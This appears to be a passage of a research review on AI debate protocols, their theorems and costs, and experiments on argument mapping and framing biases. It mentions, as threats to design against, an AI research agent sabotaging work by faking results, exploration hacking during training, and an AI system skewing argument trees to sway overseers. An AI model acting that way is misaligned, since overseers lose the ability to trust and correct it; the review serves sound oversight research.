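People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem allows human judgements to be random. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice excludes one study and estimates that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

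The work required now depends on *K*, which measures how sensitive the procedure is to small shifts in human judgement. If no answer's probability shifts by more than *ε*, the probability of the final verdict must shift by less than *Kε*. The honest debater does O(*K*²*T* log *T*) work, and the judge does O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) work and asks for O(*K*²) human judgements. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the claim is true and she defends it honestly, and at most 2/5 when it is false and Bob is honest. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the 3/5 probability to about 98%.

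The number of human judgements can be constant and still be large. With the protocol's stated constants, *K* = 1 requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer answers.

The bigger problem is that someone has to write the whole tree. This is easy with 729 leaves, but a tree with the same branching and 20 levels has about 3.5 billion. Many arguments that debate was supposed to make checkable are too long to write out.

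### Probabilities in place of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to trees that nobody writes out in full. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Instead, Alice has to find an error in Bob's estimates:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
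3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. Alice gains if these imply that Bob's earlier figure was wrong in the direction Alice named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the exchange for it.
5. At the bottom, the rules compare Bob's last probability with a human judgement.

Suppose one of the 729 leaves is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one of the three top branches is false and gives each a 1/3 chance of being the false one. Alice will probably pick a true branch, where Bob's estimate is off by 1/3. At the next level it is off by 1/9, and at the leaf by 1/729, so Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

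An honest Alice can still win. If Bob calls a true claim improbable, he must also call at least one of its subclaims improbable to stay consistent. Alice follows that subclaim down the tree until human judgement contradicts Bob. Bob's error may shrink along the way, so the rules compensate by raising the stakes at each level.

How much the error can shrink depends on the stability of the argument. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the errors are correlated, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. If three claims all have to be true, *ρ* is 3, because any one error changes the conclusion and the errors could occur on different occasions. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, *ρ* is about 4 however many studies there are, because a quarter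 of the supporting studies must fail together to reverse the majority.

The main theorem has two parts. It applies to questions of length *n* drawn from some distribution, with *q* subclaims per claim and *d* levels:

- Suppose a strategy available to Alice answers the question and every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction *γ* of questions, and the splits are *ρ*-stable on all but a fraction *γ*, with *γ* below 1/2. Then Alice has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on all but a fraction 2*γ* of questions, whatever Bob does.
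- For every strategy of Alice's and every *η* above 0, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average payoff to *p*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *p* is the probability that Alice's answer is correct. Bob needs a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) of size O(*q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/*η*²) that can consult Alice's strategy at every step.

The second part doesn't require stability. If a true argument isn't stable enough, Alice loses, so the protocol rejects some sound arguments but doesn't reward false ones.

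Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derive a result about training in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Let *η* = *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1). Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − *η*, Alice can answer all the subclaims, and that the splits are *ρ*-stable with probability at least 1 − *η*. If training brings both debaters to within less than *η* of their best payoffs, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε*.

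The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this leaves out factors that can be enormous. In the 729-leaf tree, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/3⁷, or 1/2,187. The guarantee means little unless Bob keeps *η* below that, which makes 1/*η*² larger than 4.7 million. For a claim that rests on 99 studies, 2^(3*q*) has 90 digits. The protocol is therefore practical only when each claim has a few subclaims and the tree is fairly shallow.

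The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. That preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the unconditional probability that each subclaim is wrong. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### What a developer would still have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would need to show before relying on debate. The sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The case has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, good play produces mostly correct answers, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting during use, and the remaining errors can't add up to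 a disaster.

They didn't think current techniques could support a strong case, and listed what was missing:

- Protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments, run efficiently, work without stability and limit systematic human error. They should also catch a debater who uses the same term in different senses in different branches, which prover-estimator debate doesn't do.
- More experiments. Most earlier ones used a single dataset, QuALITY, and shallow debates.
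- A defence against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful moves during training so that training won't reinforce them.
- Methods for high-stakes settings, where a few errors could do great harm before retraining corrects them.
- A better understanding of how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

### How few bits a judge can read

Debate also takes human time, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures in bits. The paper considers yes-or-no questions written as strings of bits. The debate query complexity of such a question is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well.

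One of their theorems is that if a circuit with *s* two-input gates solves the problem, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Checking that all 729 leaves are true takes 728 gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the 10 bits that identify the gate, then its output and two inputs, which makes 13 bits in total.

The main theorem is that the problems with query complexity O(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and letting the judge make random choices saves at most about three bits.

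Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit, and the theorem allows any constant multiple of it. If the circuit that checks the debate has *n*³ gates, for example, the bound is 63 bits. That is still very few, but a bit can stand for a difficult judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how long a person would take.

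The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For a small circuit this hardly matters, since Bob can recompute every gate. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, Bob may be unable to find the error, and the judge will then read 13 or 63 bits from the wrong part of the transcript.

### Sensitive arguments cost more to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, simpler protocol that replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits a claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob wins at once if he shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches a leaf, which a human judges.

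Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, and everyone has agreed to go by the majority. If the majority actually goes the other way, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be miscounted. If Bob checks one of those papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice instead claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, one miscounted paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. He can object that this argument is too sensitive to a single error.

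The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the *ρ* of prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if Alice can find a tree that answers the question and solve every node in it, and if every split has a sensitivity of at most *ρ*. If Alice's original answer is wrong and Bob follows the protocol, Alice loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, whatever Alice does. This holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honest play is also each side's best strategy against any opponent, so Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice's.

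A chance of 1/*ρ*^*d* may be small, so the debate has to be repeated. If every claim rests on a majority of 99 others, with two thirds in favour, six levels give about 940 billion leaves. With *ρ* = 4, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4,096, and about 12,300 debates are enough for a 95% chance. In the 729-leaf tree, where every leaf has to be true, *ρ* is 3 and the chance per debate is 1/729. Reaching 95% takes about 2,200 debates, three times the number of leaves, so the judge could just read every leaf instead.

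No other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues consider trees in which every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and every leaf holds a different question. They prove that for any checker that asks *m* questions of human judgement, some other set of human answers would reverse the verdict at the root but change the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. A checker therefore needs to ask at least 0.9*ρ*^*d* questions to be right 95% of the time, or 657 in the 729-leaf tree. This limit applies when Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. It might not apply if Bob could recognise flaws in some other way.

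The result favours the multi-legged arguments that safety engineers use, in which several lines of support back a conclusion that could survive the loss of any one. Checking only part of such an argument takes little work, but partial checking doesn't reduce the work for a long chain of necessary steps, such as a mathematical proof.

### Allowing for mistakes in the checking

The theorems about debate treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead considers a person who can make mistakes and who checks parts of an argument from a single AI system, without an opponent. In its running example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements, such as that a speaker's keynote and panel must not overlap.

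The person starts with an evidence score of 1. A failed check means rejection, and each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, where

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* is a lower bound on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*. The first theorem is that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, however the AI system adapts its answers. The second theorem is that if enough evidence can build up within *k* rounds, the person accepts an honestly defended true claim with probability at least *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ. Each *a* is a lower bound on the chance that the AI system answers the corresponding question adequately.

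More checks protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time, the person performs it correctly 98% of the time, and the AI system always answers adequately. Requiring five passed checks then keeps the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and a true claim is accepted at least 90% of the time. If the person is right only 90% of the time, it takes six checks to keep that risk below 5%, and a true claim is only guaranteed to be accepted at least 53% of the time.

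Random checks of the 729-leaf tree do far worse. The person would need 2,185 checks to pass before accepting a claim, so even if they made only one mistake per thousand checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be 11%.

Several small checks can still be more reliable than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick random tests of the product, for the same total effort. The upper bound on the chance of accepting a wrong product is 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests, against a target of 5%. However, these results depend on assumed figures for mental load, and if the figure for the full multiplication is halved, that method also meets the target. For any real task, someone would have to measure *c*, and the measured value would have to hold even when the AI system tries to make the check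 confusing.

### Biased judges and badly framed questions

Random mistakes tend to average out over many debates, but a systematic mistake can decide all of them. Suppose a judge is right about 728 leaves and always rejects the remaining one, which is true. A random check would seldom land on that leaf, but if Bob is trained to win, he can steer every debate there, and Alice loses with a sound argument. If the judge always accepts the only false leaf in a bad argument, no path will expose the error. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues does not help here either, because *c* would be zero for that leaf.

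Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their 2023 results would still hold if the human judge were wrong about some set of questions. Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their safety case. They suggested comparing human judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though people might have different biases in other fields. They also suggested letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Finding out how large those biases are requires experiments.

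The theorems also don't address whether the judge is asked the right question. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, both systems could argue honestly and the judge could rule correctly on passport processing times, but the verdict is useless if the traveller can't afford either trip. Barnes and Christiano added a rule that lets a debater argue that an opponent's claims are each true but misleading together, but the judge still has to decide which of the offered answers is better. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss misleading emphasis or poor framing. They propose also debating the agent's individual actions, but expect that small choices, each harmless alone, could still add up to harm.

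The published-papers example has the same weakness. If researchers seldom publish negative results, most published papers may support a false claim. Bob can dispute any of the papers or object that the majority is too small. But everyone agreed before the debate began to rely on published papers, and Bob can't challenge that decision under the protocol.

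## Experiments in which groups build argument maps

The theorems about debate assume that someone can split a claim into sensible parts and judge them. Researchers have given groups software for this since the 1990s and have often compared the results with ordinary discussion. Most studies measured how politely people talked, how much they contributed or how much they liked the software, and only a few used questions with a correct answer.

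### Tone, activity and ideas

One of the largest comparisons was part of Scholio, a project to improve the comment sections of news sites. According to the University of Westminster's *Scholio*, the researchers planned to randomly assign ordinary news readers to different discussion platforms and ask half of the groups to try to see things from other people's point of view. The platforms included Klein's Deliberatorium and Pol.is, where people vote on each other's short statements. The researchers hoped that mapping arguments, considering other people's perspectives, or both would make people more intellectually humble.

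Klein and Majdoubi's trial of the Deliberatorium against a forum appears to be part of this project. Each condition had more than 400 participants, nearly all of them in Britain. They wrote 915 posts on the forum and 812 on the map. Neither platform had moderators, although the Deliberatorium normally relies on them. A Google program that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 gave the forum posts an average of 0.19 and the map posts 0.14. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance if the posts were independent, but posts in a discussion usually aren't independent.

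Klein and Majdoubi think forums reward extreme posts because people struggle to get noticed as comments pile up, which isn't a problem on a map. They may be right, but the map also asked people to write questions, answers and arguments, and a program that reacts to wording may rate such posts lower even when they are just as dismissive. The program does make mistakes. It gave a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" 4 out of 100, and a sympathetic message to the victim of an insult 76. People also wrote only about two posts each, so there was little deliberation.

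Morrell, Smith and Spada write in *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse* that the trial also tracked intellectual humility and considered judgement, but their conference abstract gives no results for either.

In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018) asked supporters of a large Italian party how to reform the electoral law, some on a forum and some on an argument map. The forum produced more activity and more ideas, and its users thought they had collaborated better. Map users made fewer arguments that referred back to their own contributions, and they viewed and rated other people's posts more. Whether the map made people more or less active therefore depends on whether reading and rating count as activity. The forum would probably suit a group that is short of options, but a group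 that already has plenty might gain more from the map because members would read each other's posts more. The study couldn't measure correctness because electoral reform has no ground truth.

Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023), in *BCause*, tried to keep the structure and lose the awkwardness. BCause is a discussion website that sorts posts into positions and arguments for or against them, in the style of IBIS. They tested four versions:

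- a plain chat in order of time, with "like" and "thank you" buttons;
- positions and arguments, with the same buttons;
- positions and arguments, with a slider for agreement and a card that asked users, for example, how trustworthy a position was;
- all of this, plus direct replies.

Each version had three groups of 18 paid online workers, 216 people in all. Their answers to 20 questions about engagement and understanding did not differ significantly between versions, but the pattern of who interacted with whom changed. The average participant had 2.7 links to others in the chat, 3.4 with positions and arguments, and about 4.2 with the slider and cards. Two of the three chat groups split into separate clusters, but no group in the second or third version did.

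Anastasiou and De Liddo interpret this as less polarisation, but they report no measure of whether opinions moved together or apart. The network figures are also rough, because each version had only three groups. Some of the extra links may result from the design, since an argument on a structured site has to attach to somebody's position. Anastasiou and De Liddo were reassured that structure didn't seem to overload anyone, but a study this small, with a strict threshold for significance, could easily have missed a modest increase in load.

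*Designing online collaboration for the individual and social good* (Quinto, 2021) reports that adding more visual feedback to DebateHub, a similar website, improved users' experience up to a point and then made it worse.

### More agreement without more correct answers

Suthers, Vatrapu and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond threaded discussion*, asked pairs of people what had caused a disease once common among the native people of Guam, a question with a known answer. They divided the evidence into a hidden profile, in which each person's share points to a wrong answer and only the combined evidence points to the right one. One partner had evidence for aluminium in the water as the cause and against a genetic cause. The other had evidence for a genetic cause and against aluminium. Both had mixed evidence about a poison in cycad seeds, along with facts about the local diet. Combined, these suggested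 that people took in the poison by eating bats that had fed on the seeds.

Some pairs used a threaded forum, some used an evidence map with notes attached, and some used a forum and a map side by side. In the map, they linked data to hypotheses and marked the links "consistent" or "inconsistent". Partners saw each other's latest changes only after taking a break to play Tetris, which was meant to imitate the delays of online courses.

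People who used only the map proposed more hypotheses than forum users, proposed them earlier and developed them further. They were also more likely to reach the same conclusion as their partner, but no more likely to be right. Suthers reports in *Empirical Studies of the Value of Conceptually Explicit Notations in Collaborative Learning* that relatively few people in any of the three conditions worked out the role of the bats. The abstract of the 2008 article mentions the agreement but not this result.

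Few people found the correct answer, so most of the extra agreement was probably on a wrong one. If a shared map makes two reviewers agree more often without making either more accurate, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had worked separately.

The map users considered more hypotheses than anyone else, so they hadn't simply seized on the first idea. Forum users shared more information than they did, often by pasting in whole articles and leaving the discussion for the end. Suthers suspects that the map users agreed because they had worked through the hypotheses together. A week later, they also did better than people with the side-by-side version on a test that required them to combine scattered facts. So the map seems to have helped them think about the evidence, but not enough to solve a hard problem in two hours.

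An earlier laboratory study by Suthers and a colleague found changes in how students worked but no significant differences in their results. Thirty pairs of students studied similar scientific puzzles face to face, using a word processor, an evidence map or a table with hypotheses across the top and data down the side. Intelligence analysts use a similar table in a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. The table's empty cells prompted students to fill them in, and those students recorded far more relations than the researchers thought relevant. Test scores and the quality of inference in the essays did not differ significantly between the three tools, though students had spent less than an hour on the task.

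Students who made maps reused their content in their essays more than students who made tables or documents. This suggests that a map has some influence on what people think afterwards, which is good if the map is sound but could do harm if it contains a mistake or omits a hypothesis.

Maps may need to come with instructions. In a study of four ninth-grade science classes in Würzburg, Germany, some students drew evidence maps and others used Microsoft Word. Some in each group also received written criteria for good work, such as listing data against each hypothesis. The students with both a map and the criteria recorded the most evidence that conflicted with a hypothesis. The study had only four classes for the four combinations, so a good teacher or an able class could account for some of the difference.

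Longer practice seems to have a clearer effect on individuals. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) cites a meta-analysis in which a one-semester university course using argument mapping raised critical thinking scores by up to about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. These gains are in students' general skill after months of training, so they don't show that a group using a map will reach a better verdict.

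### Crowds of intelligence analysts

In 2016, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, invited proposals for CREATE, a programme to develop software that would help groups of analysts reason better. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* describes platforms on which scattered teams could assess evidence, spot missing information and challenge each other's assumptions. Four university teams took part. IARPA planned to test all four systems against individuals using ordinary office software, but so many of the unpaid volunteers dropped out that it stopped the experiment early, without usable results.

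Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne, who developed a system called BARD, had anticipated this and ran their own trial with paid participants. BARD users work in teams to build a causal Bayesian network, in which arrows represent causes and the software calculates the probabilities. Each member first works alone, then sees the others' work, discusses it anonymously and revises. The team then submits one written report.

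The trial began with 198 people in 25 BARD teams and 58 people working alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks they tackled three problems with correct answers. Markers gave points for the right probabilities and for specific observations in the justification, so the scores reflect both correctness and explanation. The advantage of the BARD teams, in standard deviations of the scores of people working alone, was as follows:

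| Problem | Main difficulty | BARD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | Combining probabilities, at an introductory level | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | Learning that one cause occurred makes another less likely | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Two pieces of evidence may share the same errors | 1.4 |

These effects are huge, even though the people working alone were trained in pen-and-paper methods good enough to solve every problem. But the comparison was unfair to them because they had no teammates, and a team can do well just by submitting its best member's report. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people will score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average person, and the BARD teams had about five active members. Picking the best report would therefore account for most of the advantage on the cyberattack problem, even if the network contributed nothing. The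 researchers thought it highly unlikely that groups using Google Docs could have beaten the BARD teams, but they didn't run that comparison.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, individuals using a version of BARD without the group features beat individuals using Microsoft Word by 0.8 standard deviations, or by 1.4 if only their answers counted and not their justifications. So the network helps even a person working alone to get the right answer.

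It helps under favourable conditions, though. BARD's team had chosen problems well suited to Bayesian networks, and the problem statements supplied the probabilities. *Individuals vs. BARD* compares the software to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly whether or not they are true. That helps a lot when people have trouble with shared evidence. But an overseer of an AI system will seldom have these probabilities, and if the AI supplies them, the overseer has to judge them too.

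SWARM, from the University of Melbourne, by contrast, didn't require analysts to build argument maps, although one of its leaders, Tim van Gelder, had earlier written on argument mapping. Route Fifty's *Building machine parts for intelligence analysts* (2017) describes SWARM as a tool rather like Google Docs that encouraged natural debate and didn't force analysts into a formal logical structure. In a method called "contending analyses", team members write rival analyses of the same problem, comment on and improve them, and vote for the best. People who don't want to write a whole analysis can contribute sources or feedback. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, IARPA chose only SWARM for the programme's second phase. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) describes another CREATE team that also opted for flexibility.

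*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports that, in SWARM's main study, groups of professional analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their organisations' usual tools, by 1.37 standard deviations. The tasks and comparisons differ too much to rank SWARM against BARD. But the SWARM groups made this gain without an argument map, which makes it harder to credit maps with what groups achieve when they use one. The study scored the quality of the reasoning, not whether the conclusions were true.

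*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022) compares how well justified an answer seems with how close it is to the truth. Teams of 5 to 21 people answered 17 problems with known solutions and explained their answers. The problems ranged from law school admission questions to finding where a photograph was taken. Raters then saw two explanations at a time and picked the better justified one. When one answer was closer to the truth than the other, 218 online workers preferred its explanation 68% of the time. Six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning did so 78% of the time on a smaller set of problems.

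Good reasoning and correct answers therefore go together, but even the experts preferred the worse answer more than a fifth of the time. They did worst on a probability problem for which only 7% of the answers were correct, picking the more accurate one 45% of the time, slightly below chance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, since the online workers picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time on a problem about the source of a text, for which only 17% of the answers were correct. The teams were presumably trying to be right, and a writer who wanted to mislead the raters might have fooled them more often.

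### Why people avoid mapping

Argument mapping has never caught on widely, and the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument mapping tools* offers some reasons. People need a long time to learn the tools and have to fit what they say into a fixed format. A map also separates remarks that would follow one another in a conversation, because a reply may belong in a distant branch, and it leaves out much of what people say to make sense of the arguments.

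In IARPA's abandoned CREATE test, systems with longer training lost more people during it. BARD's training took only two hours, on a subject that commercial courses teach in two or three days, but BARD teams still lost more than twice the share of people during training that the comparison group did. Once the work had begun, BARD users were slightly less likely to leave than people working alone. The training seems to have been a bigger obstacle than using the tool, at least for people who were paid and worked with others.

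Conversation suffered when Suthers moved the evidence map online. Ten pairs of students worked on the same puzzles as the face-to-face pairs, with a chat window beside the map. The face-to-face students nearly always talked about an idea before adding it, and could point to anything on the screen, however old. The online pairs put ideas straight into the map and used the chat mostly for banter and dividing up the work. When they wrote "this" or "it", they usually meant whatever had changed last. Their essays scored lower on combining information from different places. The map had become their main way to communicate, but it gave them no way to record doubts about how to interpret a finding.

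### Leaving the mapping to AI

Software can now help sort posts into argument maps. In *AM4DSP*, Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues (2025) trained language models to label posts on BCause. On 500 new statements, their best model scored 0.89 out of 1 for telling positions from evidence and 0.90 for telling support from attack. If that means roughly one wrong label in ten, a map with 100 links would put about ten reasons on the wrong side. Splitting a post into its separate claims and premises was harder, and the best score was 0.77. They deliberately used small, free models, some of them years old, so newer models would presumably do better.

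Even accurate labels would remove only part of the work, because BCause users still choose which position an argument belongs under, and that choice takes most of the thought. At the time of publication, nobody had tested the new functions with users.

In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia (2026) propose that AI also place contributions in the map. In their design, participants write ordinary prose. One AI agent asks them questions about it, a second turns it into a personal map, and a third adds the finished text to the group's map and merges near-duplicate claims. Participants can check their personal maps and revise their text before submitting it.

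Their worked example shows why the checking matters. A student types that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially large spreadsheets. The AI agent records the claim "Collaborative editing is confusing" and supports it with a point about information overload. The student had mentioned neither editing nor overload. This small change turns a complaint about certain documents into a claim about a way of working, which other people would then argue about. The design also lets an AI agent decide which claims are the same, and the example about immortality showed that this decision can make an objection count against an argument it never addressed.

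Bhatia and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system, but they cite encouraging studies of related ones. In one study, an AI facilitator that kept an IBIS tree in the background made discussions more comprehensive and users more satisfied. In another, people who brainstormed with AI agents of this kind each had more ideas and felt less hesitant about contributing them. Both results suggest that a group can benefit from a map without having to draw it, though neither is about correctness.

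A bot can also introduce missing arguments without changing the format of a conversation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which small groups talked for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot looked for arguments that nobody had raised, picked one at random and asked whether people had considered it. This widened the range of arguments, even when people knew that the bot was an AI system. The bot's explanations of the arguments came from researchers who had coded earlier survey responses, so it could identify missing arguments much better than it could on an unfamiliar question.

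AI systems may well remove the tedium of mapping, but the labour may be part of what makes a map useful. Suthers expected shared maps to help because people who want to change one feel they should get their partner's agreement, and so discuss the ideas behind the change. People don't need to negotiate over links that software has already drawn. Bhatia and colleagues have a related worry, citing a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. An overseer who receives a finished map from an AI system misses whatever people learn by building one and benefits only from its layout.

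## Experiments on first framings, early votes and missing branches

An overseer who receives a finished argument tree also receives somebody else's framing. The tree may lock in whatever came first in three ways: readers may not notice that a branch is missing, early votes may sway later ones, and judges may side with whoever speaks first. There is good experimental evidence for the first two effects. The evidence on speaking order is mixed, and the most striking result comes from only four stories.

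### Pruned trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system might fail. The failure is at the root, and its possible causes branch off below. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when some causes are missing.

One experiment used a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other participants did the same with a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Cars still fail for those reasons, so these participants should have counted such cases under "all other problems".

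Most of them didn't. The table shows how many of the 100 cases people assigned to anything other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine:

| | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| College students | 47 | 14 |
| Experienced mechanics | 44 | 22 |

Students with the full tree put 8 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the three branches that the pruned tree lacked. With the pruned tree, the number under "all other problems" rose by only 6, to 14. The mechanics did better, but they still put half of the cases that belonged in that category elsewhere, even though they certainly knew that ignitions fail.

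In the experiment, two similar groups gave very different answers about cars because they saw different versions of the tree. That is entrenchment, whichever answer is closer to the truth. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but when the researchers split one branch into two, people judged its causes to be more important. An AI system that builds a tree could therefore make its preferred explanation look stronger by spreading it over several branches and grouping the alternatives together.

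People also don't realise how much they have missed. In *Decision Making*, a later chapter on designing and running a space station, Fischhoff wrote that people don't think of options that aren't in front of them, so they believe their analysis is more thorough than it is. He added that such judgement problems generally persist even when people work harder, get clearer instructions or have more at stake. Working in a group may help or hurt, depending on how carefully members check each other's work and how independent their perspectives are.

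A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found the same "pruning bias". People who knew more about the subject were less biased, but even they did not fully adjust for what was missing. An overseer who knows less than the AI system is therefore likely to be among the more biased.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations, each of which would call for a different remedy. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that aren't on the page, so a prompt to think of more should help. The second is ambiguity, meaning that people may be unsure where one category ends and the next begins. Someone who files an ignition failure under "other engine problems" hasn't forgotten it, and clearer labels would fix that. The third is credibility, meaning that readers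 may assume whoever drew the tree listed the main causes. That assumption is often sensible for an engineer's diagram, but much less so for a tree drawn by an AI system that is trying to win an argument.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) treats the fault-tree result as one case of a general pattern. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has a support *s*(*A*), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

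*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

If *A* consists of two possibilities that can't both happen, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then listing them separately gives them at least as much support in total as the general description:

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

The mechanics' answers show how large the gap can be. Suppose the three branches present in both trees have a support of 56, and the other causes have a support of 44 when the tree lists them. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" got 22%, which implies a support of only about 16, because 16 / (56 + 16) is 22%. Lumping those causes together therefore reduced their support by nearly two thirds. For the students, the same calculation gives a reduction of about four fifths.

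Sloman and colleagues (2004) found an exception, which is that people can judge a category less probable when its description lists untypical examples. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, although the two are the same. Someone who wanted to play down a rival explanation could therefore leave it as a vague heading or list weak examples under it.

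Support theory predicts how judgements move between versions of a tree, but not which version gives the right answer. Splitting one cause into ten pieces may lead people to overrate that cause. Fault trees are also an imperfect match for argument trees, because the causes in a fault tree compete for shares of 100 cases, while several arguments for the same conclusion can all be sound. The closest parallels are a map with rival answers to one question and a safety case that lists the ways an AI system might cause harm and could omit an important one.

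### The first vote

Votes can entrench a claim even when the tree is complete. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave new comments on a social news website an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. They needed to randomize because a comment with good early ratings may simply be a good comment.

The fake up-vote made later users 32% more likely to rate the comment positively. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that it raised final scores by 25%. Some users followed down-votes, but others voted to correct them, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Herding also varied with the topic and with whether the opinions came from friends or enemies.

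An early vote might change the result by attracting a different kind of voter or by changing what people think of the comment. The researchers could examine both possibilities because they could follow the same users over time. They found little sign that the up-vote drew in unusually positive people, but users did change the proportion of up-votes they gave. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

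In an argument tree, a small change in votes can change the verdict on a claim if the two sides are close. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument and one attacking argument, and ten people consider each argument. Four vote for each and the others stay neutral. Under the voting method described earlier, both arguments score 0.7, and DF-QuAD leaves the claim at 0.5. If an early up-vote raises the supporting argument's total by 25%, from four votes to five, its score becomes 0.75 and the claim rises to 0.525. A system that labels claims true above 0.5 would then label this one true because of the early up-vote.

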